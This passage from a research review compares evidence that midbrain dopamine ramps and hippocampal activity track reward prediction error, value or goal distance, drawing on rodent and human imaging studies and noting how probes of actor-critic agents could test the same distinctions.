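A further test changed how fast the scene moved. At double speed, an animal covers two squares in the time it normally takes to cover one, so value rises by 0.19 instead of 0.1 in the final stretch of the example, while the value at the goal is the same at any speed. The ramps peaked higher at double speed and lower at half speed, and the mouse's own running speed didn't predict their size.

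Larger drops of water increased both the ramps and the bursts after jumps. Mice that had not learned to expect water in the corridor showed no bursts after jumps, so surprise at the sudden change of scenery can't explain them.

Kim and colleagues fitted mathematical models of both signals to the data. The prediction-error model fitted much better in every experiment with jumps, pauses or speed changes, but the two models fitted about equally well on ordinary trials. Decoding distance from an agent that follows its usual routes has a similar weakness, because the competing explanations predict nearly the same thing on those routes.

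Another experiment replaced the corridor with a black bar that moved down a screen, and the mouse received water when the bar reached a certain height. Dopamine ramped here too, and responded to jumps, pauses and speed changes in much the same way. The ramp therefore doesn't require distance in space. Any cue that shows steady progress towards a reward may be enough.

Some of these results conflict with the earlier study. Howe and colleagues found no relationship between a rat's running speed and the peak of its ramp, and when a rat paused in the middle of a run, dopamine stayed high or dipped only slightly. Both findings fit the idea that dopamine tracks value better than the idea that it tracks value's rate of change. The studies differ in species, task and method of measurement, and the experimenters controlled the pauses in the virtual corridor. The jumps are still the stronger evidence,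 because a value signal would not be expected to overshoot and come back down.

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, Farrell, Lak and Saleem (2022) recorded from the cell bodies of midbrain dopamine neurons while eight mice learned to find an unmarked reward zone in a virtual corridor. The mice had to run through the corridor themselves. A lick inside the zone released sweetened water at once; otherwise, the water came at the end of the zone.

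The ramps became steeper with training and were steeper on trials where the mouse later licked in the right place. The corridor was the same on every trial, so position alone can't explain these differences. Running speed can't either, because the mice generally slowed down as dopamine rose. A learning model that estimated both its position and the value of each action produced prediction errors that ramped similarly. Steeper ramps also came before more accurate licking on the next trial, as expected from a signal that drives learning. However, value should also grow as mice learn where the water is, so these results separate the ramp from value less clearly than the jumps do.

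### Changing rewards and barriers separately

In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023) changed rewards and routes independently. Their maze was a triangle 1.3 metres on each side, divided into 49 hexagonal spaces, with a drinking port at each corner. Each port gave sugar water with its own probability, such as 90%, 50% or 10%. Barriers blocked some of the hexagons. After every 50 to 70 trips between ports, they either changed the probabilities or moved one barrier, depending on the session.

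The ten rats preferred ports with a higher chance of reward and ports that were closer, and when a barrier moved they shifted towards the new shorter routes. In nine of the rats, dopamine in the striatum rose reliably on the way to a port. This ramp was larger when the port had a higher chance of reward, and when the rat had been rewarded on its last visit there.

Krausz and colleagues then calculated a value for each hexagon and direction of travel from the estimated chance of reward and the remaining distance to it, given the current barriers. This map of values resembled the dopamine levels along the rats' routes and explained much more of the variation in dopamine than running speed did.

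The maze experiment gave evidence for two processes by which the brain updates these values. One works step by step along the path the rat took. Suppose a rat passes through hexagons A, B and C and then finds an unexpected reward. Only C's value rises at first. On the next run, moving from B to C takes the rat somewhere that is now better than expected, so B's value rises. A's value rises on the run after that. The dopamine recordings showed this pattern. After one reward among several failures on the same path, a bump in dopamine appeared near the port and moved farther back along the path on later runs.

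The other process updates the values of places that the rat did not pass through. A reward at a port raised dopamine on the next approach even when the rat took a different route, including in hexagons that weren't on the earlier route. Step-by-step learning couldn't have changed the values of those hexagons, so the rat must have used knowledge of the maze's layout to infer that every route to the port had become more valuable. A model with both processes matched the dopamine recordings and predicted the rats' turns better than a model with either one alone.

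A value signal can therefore change across a whole maze after a single trial, so a fast update doesn't rule out a value estimate.

Moving the barriers had a less expected effect. When a rat came across a newly opened hexagon, dopamine rose sharply, about as much as it did after a reward. A newly blocked hexagon produced a much smaller response or none. An opening can shorten the route to a port, which raises the value of the rat's position and would produce a positive prediction error. Krausz and colleagues say the signal looks like some kind of error, but it isn't clear which kind.

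They interpret the ramps as value and call this the most parsimonious explanation, though they didn't design the study to test the prediction-error accounts. Their map of values can't distinguish value from prediction error by itself, because if value is discounted exponentially with distance, its rate of change at a steady speed has the same shape.

The maze allows the earlier comparison between places with equal value but different distances. At γ = 0.9 per hexagon, a place ten hexagons from a 90% port has about the same value as a place four or five hexagons from a 50% port. Krausz and colleagues fitted all the places together, so their results don't show whether dopamine was equal at two such places.

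### Why ramps appear in some tasks and fade in others

If ramps are prediction errors, something must stop learning from removing them. *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control* (2026) proposes that the brain has two estimates of value. A slow learning process stores one of them, the *cached* value. The other is an *inferred* value, which the brain works out from knowledge of its surroundings, such as the distance to a goal and the reward there. In this model, the prediction error before the reward is

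δ = γ[k·V_inf(s′) + (1 − k)·V_cache(s′)] − V_cache(s)

where k is the weight on the inferred value. The inferred value affects only what the animal expects after the move. The reasoning is that the error exists to correct the cached value, so the brain should compare the cached value with the best estimate available.

Suppose the inferred value is already correct and the cached value has so far reached a fraction f of the correct value everywhere. Because γV(s′) equals V(s) along a shortest route, the formula then reduces to

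δ = k(1 − f)·V(s)

With k = 0.5 and half the learning done, the error is a quarter of the value at every square before the final move. It is a true prediction error, but recordings from normal runs would show a scaled copy of the value curve. This would explain why dopamine levels in the hexagonal maze resemble a map of values, and it also allows the quick updates on routes that a rat hasn't just taken. A sudden jump forward still causes a burst, because the next state's value is then much higher than the current cached value.

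To reproduce the pauses, the model also assumes that an animal standing still away from the reward predicts nothing from the inferred values, so its simulations switch those values off while the scene is frozen. The formula also implies that ramps fade in an unchanging environment as f approaches 1. *Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function* (2026) likewise combines a fast calculation of value with a slower stored one, and explains both the fading and the effect of speed.

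The evidence on whether dopamine ramps fade with training is mixed. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier navigation study in which ramps weakened with repeated training, but the ramps they recorded stayed stable over eight days. They found that the time between trials did affect the ramps.

In the main experiment, mice heard an eight-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed pitch steadily, indicating how close the reward was. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped only when the tone changed and the average gap was 8 seconds. Ramps appeared or disappeared on the first day after a switch between conditions. When the average gap was 8 seconds, ramps tended to be weaker after longer gaps. The mice licked in anticipation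 of the reward in every condition, so they had learned to expect it even when there was no ramp.

Floeder and colleagues repeated the test with mice running through a virtual corridor. The ramps again appeared only with short gaps, although the mice ran equally fast before the reward in both conditions.

The distance to the reward and its size were the same with short and long gaps, so neither can explain why the ramps vanished with long gaps. A value estimate that includes rewards from later trials does depend on the gap, because a shorter wait makes those rewards worth more, but this effect is too small to explain the loss of the ramps. If a reward loses 5% of its value for each second of delay, and rewards come about 17 seconds apart in one condition and 64 seconds apart in the other, values are about 65% higher with the short gap. The ramp should therefore be smaller with the long gap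 but still present.

The two-process formula doesn't include the gap between trials either, although the brain might put more weight on inferred values when trials follow each other quickly. Floeder and colleagues favour a different theory, in which dopamine helps animals learn what causes a reward by looking back at the events before it. When events come close together, the brain keeps a shorter memory of them, and in simulations a short memory combined with cues of steady progress produces ramps. Approaching a reward doesn't automatically produce a ramp, and no current theory explains all of the findings equally well.

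### Dopamine and the direction of travel

Dopamine most strongly resembles an error term in a recent experiment on steering. Brown, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value*, recorded dopamine across the striatum while mice moved past visual cues. The response to a cue depended on how the animal's speed and direction compared with the best path to its goal. According to Neuroscience News's report on the study, dopamine rose when the mouse headed towards the goal and fell when it headed away, and the effect grew with speed. A separate response reflected how strongly the cue predicted reward, and the two responses differed in timing and in where they were strongest.

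This signal can be positive or negative, unlike distance, and it depends on a goal. Yet Brown and colleagues reproduced both responses with the reward prediction error of a standard learning algorithm that received information about movement and vision. Expected reward rises as a mouse moves towards a reward and falls as it moves away, so an error about the direction of travel can arise from predictions of reward. It is not yet known whether the mice use the signal to correct their course. Technology Networks reports that the group is now investigating whether the signal is essential for learning, for decisions during movement or for both.

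In Karin and Alon's reward-taxis model, an animal runs faster while its expected reward is rising. Its movement and dopamine level affect each other in a feedback loop. If the model is right, a dopamine signal calculated from value also guides the animal.

There is some evidence for each half of the loop. Kim and colleagues showed that faster progress raises dopamine, and Krausz and colleagues found that dopamine levels predicted a rat's running speed a moment later. But the mice in the study by Farrell and colleagues slowed down while their dopamine rose, so speed can't simply follow dopamine in every task. Reward size is also a problem for the model, which predicts that multiplying all expected rewards by a constant makes no lasting difference. In the virtual corridor, the ramps and bursts were larger in blocks of trials with larger drops of water, though the mice may not have fully adapted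 within a block.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Much of the work in these experiments went into inferring the animals' value estimates. Kim and colleagues needed jumps from several places to learn the shape of the value curve, and Krausz and colleagues had to estimate values from the rewards each rat had received. In an actor-critic agent, a researcher can record the value head's output directly, alongside the decoded distance, and calculate the prediction error from it exactly.

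The sudden jumps are less useful for testing a decoded distance than they were for dopamine, where they separated the level of value from its rate of change. A distance and a value estimate are both levels, so after a jump both should move to a new level and stay there, as the earlier table of predictions shows. Holding the agent still for a few steps could be a useful check. The output of a probe that reads distance should stay constant, while the output of one that relies on a signal of recent progress should drift.

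Changing the reward does work as a test for agents, and it can be a stricter test than in rats. Howe and colleagues showed that dopamine ramps grew with the reward, but they had no independent measure of how much the rat's value estimate had grown. In an agent, the value head's output provides that measure.

A ramping prediction error may have no counterpart in a trained agent. In standard actor-critic methods, the training algorithm calculates the error outside the network, from the value head's output and the rewards, and stops when training ends. An animal keeps learning throughout an experiment, so its error signals are still active during the recording. An agent with memory that receives its last reward as an input might learn to calculate something similar in its hidden state, but the training method doesn't require this.

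Howe and colleagues measured dopamine concentration and then compared it with the rat's position, whereas a probe's output resembles distance partly because the researcher fitted it to distance. Dopamine is only one of many signals in the brain, so its sensitivity to reward doesn't rule out a separate representation of distance elsewhere, such as in the hippocampus.

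## Detours and changed goal values in studies of the hippocampus

The hippocampus is a brain structure that helps people and animals remember places and find their way. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the person or animal is in a particular area, and its overall activity often changes with the distance to a goal. Some researchers have varied path length separately from straight-line distance, while others have changed the reward at the goal. To tell a path-distance signal from a value signal, an experiment has to change path length and reward independently.

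### Navigating Soho on film

Howard, Javadi and colleagues (2014), in *The Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Encode the Path and Euclidean Distances*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan the brains of 24 people as they watched first-person films of routes through Soho, London. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The participants had studied maps of the area and toured it on foot the day before.

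Each participant watched ten films. In five, they received a goal, indicated whether it was to their left or right, and chose the direction of the shortest route before each junction. The goal changed four or five times per film. Participants were right about 80% of the time at junctions. The other five films were control routes, which had the same format but required no navigation. In these, participants answered whether they could buy a drink at the goal, and at junctions they pressed the button they were told to.

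Streets help separate path distance from straight-line distance, because the shortest route sometimes leads away from the goal at first. A change of goal alters both distances at once. Sometimes the filmed route also included a wrong turn, which made the remaining path longer but hardly changed the straight-line distance at that moment. The two distances still tended to vary together, so Howard and colleagues repeated their analysis of the walking periods without the quarter of moments at which the correlation was strongest, and the results held.

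Activity in different brain regions tracked different distances, depending on what the participant was doing. The entorhinal cortex, listed in the table, is next to the hippocampus and contains grid cells.

| Moment | Region | More active when |
|---|---|---|
| Moving along a street | Posterior hippocampus | The path to the goal was longer |
| Moving along a street | Anterior hippocampus | The straight-line distance was longer |
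| Choosing at a junction | Posterior hippocampus | The goal was closer along the path and more directly ahead |
| Receiving a new goal | Right entorhinal cortex | The straight-line distance had changed more |
| Forced detour | Right posterior hippocampus | The path had grown more |

The anterior hippocampus is the least certain of these, because a closer analysis found its response was not specific to straight-line distance. Elapsed time and distance already travelled did not explain the results for moving along a street.

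None of these correlations reached significance on the control routes. Each film was a navigation route for some participants and a control route for others, so the images alone can't explain the difference. A person who isn't trying to reach a goal also has no reason to look forward to reaching it, so the lack of significant correlations fits both the value reading and the error reading. It fits the location reading less well, because the control films showed the street names and the goals too, though participants may have stopped keeping track of where they were.

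The posterior hippocampus was more active far from the goal while participants moved along a street, but more active near the goal when they chose a direction. A region that signalled only value or only distance would not switch like this. The activity may instead reflect how much work the hippocampus is doing, since some models of navigation suggest that a longer path takes more computation.

The entorhinal response to new goals is difficult to explain as a value estimate. An accurate estimate should depend on the length of the path to the goal, but this response was related to the straight-line distance. Value should also rise when the new goal is closer and fall when it is farther away, but the response was about equally strong in both cases. It seems to depend on how much the distance changed, not on the new distance.

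### What a detour changes

In *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, Spiers and Gilbert (2015) reviewed nine brain-imaging studies of detours, including the Soho study. All nine found that detours increased activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning. None found an overall increase in the hippocampus, and two found a decrease.

In the Soho study, detours that added more distance produced more activity in the right posterior hippocampus, while prefrontal activity did not depend on the added distance. The evidence for the hippocampal effect is weaker than for the other results. The correlation was significant on navigation routes and not on control routes, but the difference between the two was not significant. Spiers and Gilbert describe this difference as significant, which contradicts the original paper.

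The value reading also predicts a response to the length of a detour, as in the earlier example of a wall. The sudden drop in value is a negative reward prediction error, and the drop is larger for longer detours, so a region that signals the size of such errors would respond more to long detours than to short ones.

Howard and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Reaching a goal is rewarding, and it becomes more likely as the remaining path gets shorter. They suggest varying travel speed, travel costs and rewards to separate distance, time and expected reward. They single out the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region whose activity also increased with path distance, because earlier studies linked it to the probability of reward.

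Simon and Daw treated changes of route as changes in value. They scanned people as they moved through a four-by-four grid with four rewarded locations. One-way doors connected the squares, and at each move every door had a 1 in 24 chance of reversing. From the participants' choices, Simon and Daw estimated the value of each path, assuming that people planned with a map of the maze. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex correlated with these values. Researchers can therefore describe a response to a blocked route as value in one study and as path distance in another.

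Detours can help distinguish a distance signal from a value signal even when the reward stays the same, if people discount strongly. At γ = 0.9, a detour of ten extra moves lowers the value by 0.43 if the goal was 5 moves away, but only by 0.09 if it was 20 moves away. A signal for added path length would respond equally to both. If value instead falls in a straight line with distance, both detours lower it equally and the comparison can't distinguish the two signals. Howard and colleagues reported how activity varied with the added distance, but not whether this depended on how close the goal had been.

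All the detours made the path longer, so the results also don't show whether the hippocampus responds to longer paths or to any large change. Opening a shortcut would help distinguish the two. Spiers and Gilbert predict that hippocampal activity will correlate with the length of the new shortcut.

Studies of hippocampal damage offer some evidence about whether detours require the hippocampus. In the one rat study that Spiers and Gilbert found, rats learned a maze two weeks before surgery on the hippocampus. When a barrier later blocked their route, they still headed purposefully for the goal but often failed to take the best detour. The evidence from people is mixed. Two patients with extensive damage described detours through their home towns as well as healthy people did, while a patient born with hippocampal damage described longer routes than healthy people. But damage removes position,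 distance and any value information together, so we can't tell from these studies which of them detours require.

### Familiar and newly learned campuses

In *Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation* (2019), Patai, Javadi and colleagues used a similar task with 25 students from two London universities. Each student navigated simulations of their own campus, which they had known for at least two years, and the other university's campus, which they had learned in the days before the scan. Half of the routes were again controls, on which the students followed instructions.

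On the new campus, the right posterior hippocampus was more active when the goal was closer, the opposite of what Howard and colleagues found for people moving along a street. On the familiar campus, hippocampal activity in this region rose with distance to the goal, but only when at least three turns lay ahead. The retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, was more active far from the goal, but only on the familiar campus. None of these effects appeared on the control routes.

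Patai and colleagues suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the environment. Soho has more junctions and more distinctive landmarks, so people may plan more and recall more details on a long route there. However, they found no effect when they replaced path distance with the number of turns ahead.

Studies of rats have produced similarly conflicting results. Spiers, Olafsdottir and Lever (2018), in *Hippocampal CA1 activity correlated with the distance to the goal*, found that activity in CA1, part of the hippocampus, rose with distance, as some earlier studies had found and others had not. They suggest that tasks may differ in how they give rewards and in whether the difficult decisions come early or late in the journey. If a region's activity can rise with distance in one task and fall in another, the direction of the change is poor evidence that the region represents either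 value or distance.

The campus study separates path distance from straight-line distance less well than the Soho study does. Patai and colleagues describe the two as highly correlated, because the layout of the campuses limited the choice of routes. The effects of path distance remained when they added straight-line distance to the analysis. The retrosplenial effect was less robust and disappeared when they analysed only the midpoints of streets, leaving out the moments when participants entered a new street. There were also too few detours to analyse, about eight per person in each condition. The study did not vary the reward for reaching a goal independently of the route.

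### Moving roadblocks in a virtual city

In *Integration of Euclidean and path distances in hippocampal maps*, Ottink, de Haas and Doeller (2025) studied how the hippocampus stores distances between places. Thirty-two participants learned the locations of eight objects in a virtual city and the shortest routes between them. Three roadblocks forced detours between some pairs of objects. After participants had learned the routes, the experimenters moved two roadblocks, which lengthened some paths and shortened others without changing any straight-line distance.

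Ottink and colleagues scanned participants while they looked at pictures of the objects. For each pair of objects, the researchers measured whether the patterns of hippocampal activity had become more alike since an earlier scan. They expected similarity to increase most for objects that were close together. The method therefore measures stored relationships between places, rather than a signal that changes as someone approaches a goal.

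The roadblocks reduced the correlation between path distance and straight-line distance to 0.57. In an earlier study that Ottink and colleagues cite, straight-line distance and remembered travel time correlated at 0.9. At 0.57, one distance accounts for about a third of the variation in the other, which leaves enough independent variation to separate them. But participants moved at a constant speed, so path distance correlated with travel time at 0.99 before the roadblocks moved and 0.96 afterwards. If the brain discounts rewards by time, path distance is therefore also hard to separate from value.

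Participants knew both kinds of distance well. Their estimates correlated with the true path distances at 0.83 and with the true straight-line distances at 0.79. The brain data were less clear. In the left hippocampus, similarity increased most for pairs that were close by both measures (p = 0.048 after correction for three tests), but the separate effect of each distance was a larger increase for distant pairs.

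These separate effects are hard to interpret because the regression also included the product of the two distances. With that product included, the separate effect of one distance is its effect when the other is coded 0. Ottink and colleagues coded short distances as 1 and long ones as 2, so no pair of objects had a distance coded 0.

Moving the roadblocks had no detectable effect on hippocampal similarity across all participants (p = 0.46 on the left and 0.82 on the right). Ottink and colleagues then used behavior in a separate maze to divide the participants into response learners, who tended to repeat the same turn, and place learners, who tended to go back to the same location. In the 15 response learners, patterns in the left hippocampus became relatively more alike for objects whose path had become shorter (p = 0.048). The 12 place learners showed no such effect. The difference between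 the groups had a p-value of 0.028, which would rise to about 0.056 after correction for testing both sides of the brain. These results are weak evidence that the hippocampus updates stored path distances.

An updated path distance would not rule out value either. Each object was the goal equally often, so the value of starting at one object with another as the goal would fall as the path between them got longer. A goal-conditioned value function, like those trained to recover distances, would therefore contain much the same relationships between objects as the path distances do.

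### Place cells when goals change in value

The three human studies did not vary reward. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019) varied it in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* while recording from 104 place cells in six rats. The rats moved around a circular arena, 76 centimetres across, with two unmarked goal zones. If a rat waited in either zone for two seconds, an overhead dispenser dropped food that rolled to an unpredictable spot. The rat then had to search for the food, so it usually ate away from the goal.

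Sessions lasted 16 minutes. Both goals gave one pellet in some sessions, while in others one goal gave one pellet and the other gave none or three. Nothing signalled the change, but the rats soon spent more time at the better goal.

The place cells' activity did not track these changes. Their firing rates were about the same at the better goal and the worse one. Their maps of the arena were as stable when goal values changed as when they stayed equal, with an average correlation of 0.69 in both cases. Up to a quarter of the cells changed their firing at a goal in at least one session when its value changed. Chance could explain much of this, since a cell tested four times at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Of the 29 cells that Duvelle and colleagues could test repeatedly, none responded consistently to value.

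Some cells also fired outside their usual areas while the rat waited at a goal, and this firing rose during the two-second wait. Duvelle and colleagues found the same rise at goals that gave no food, which suggests that it didn't reflect growing anticipation of food. The firing may have confirmed to the rat that it was in the right place.

The comparison between the two goals is less sensitive to value than it appears. The rats made about four visits a minute, so the value of being at one goal includes later rewards from the other. Suppose a rat alternates between a goal with three pellets and one with one pellet, and a reward loses 10% of its value for each visit the rat has to wait. The value of arriving at the three-pellet goal is then only about 5% higher than that of arriving at the other. But both values are about twice as high as in a session where each goal gives one pellet. Comparing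 the same goal across sessions is therefore the stronger test, and the repeated recordings of 29 cells provide it.

Duvelle and colleagues measured place cells' firing at the goals and the stability of the cells' maps. They did not measure a signal that changed steadily as the rat approached, so the result does not yet apply to distance signals. The location reading requires a value-free map of positions, but another part of the brain, or other cells in the hippocampus, could still carry a distance that depends on reward. One useful test would be to train a distance probe on the sessions with equal rewards and apply it, without retraining, to those with unequal rewards.

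Recordings at barriers also suggest that place cells mostly represent location. Spiers and Gilbert describe experiments by Alvernhe and colleagues, who blocked a rat's usual path through a maze. Place cells near the change altered their firing, while cells far from the goal changed little. If each cell's firing depended on path distance or value, a barrier should affect firing at every place whose shortest route to the goal it blocked. However, when a shortcut opened, some cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, changed their firing elsewhere in the maze.

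### Cells that follow a goal or a reward

Some hippocampal cells are better candidates for a distance signal. Patai and colleagues cite neurons in flying bats that each fire at a particular distance from a goal, with more of them firing close to it. The 2021 review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes "reward-predictive" cells in animals that moved along a virtual track. When the experimenters moved the reward from the end of the track to the middle, these cells still fired at the same position relative to the reward, while ordinary place cells kept firing in the same part of the track.

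Moving a reward changes distance and value together, so this experiment can't separate them. *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* (2009) proposes that some hippocampal cells signal the value of what the animal has already seen. In this model, activity first appears near the goal and then spreads back towards the start of the route as the animal learns, but only on trips to the correct goal. Such cells would follow a moved reward because their firing predicts it. Changing the size of the reward without moving it would show whether their firing depends on value.

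Several groups have varied reward while recording from the hippocampus, with conflicting results. The 2021 review describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which the two arms of a T-shaped maze had different probabilities of reward. About 15% of CA1 cells reflected the rat's choice and its outcome on the present and earlier trials. Duvelle and colleagues mention another study in which place cells fired more after rats chose the option with the lowest chance of reward, but only when a reward was coming. They suggest the rats were responding to surprise. They also cite an earlier experiment in which varying the number of drops of water at a location had no effect on place cells. These studies concern choices, outcomes and rewarded places, and a cell could respond to any of those without representing the distance to a goal.

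### The missing combination

The table shows which variables the four main studies changed separately from the others.

| Study | Path length | Straight-line distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Yes, at detours | Partly, through the street layout and new goals | No |
| Patai and colleagues | Partly, but highly correlated with straight-line distance | Partly, but highly correlated with path length | No |
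| Ottink and colleagues | Yes, by moving roadblocks | Partly, through the choice of object pairs | No |
| Duvelle and colleagues | No, because the arena was open | No, because it matched path length | Yes |

None of these four hippocampal studies changed path length and reward independently in the same experiment. Krausz and colleagues did so with barriers and drinking ports in their hexagonal maze, but they recorded dopamine in the striatum. A comparable experiment in the hippocampus would need to record goal-distance cells, or another signal that changes on the way to a goal, while varying the barriers and rewards and keeping the straight-line distance to the goal fixed.
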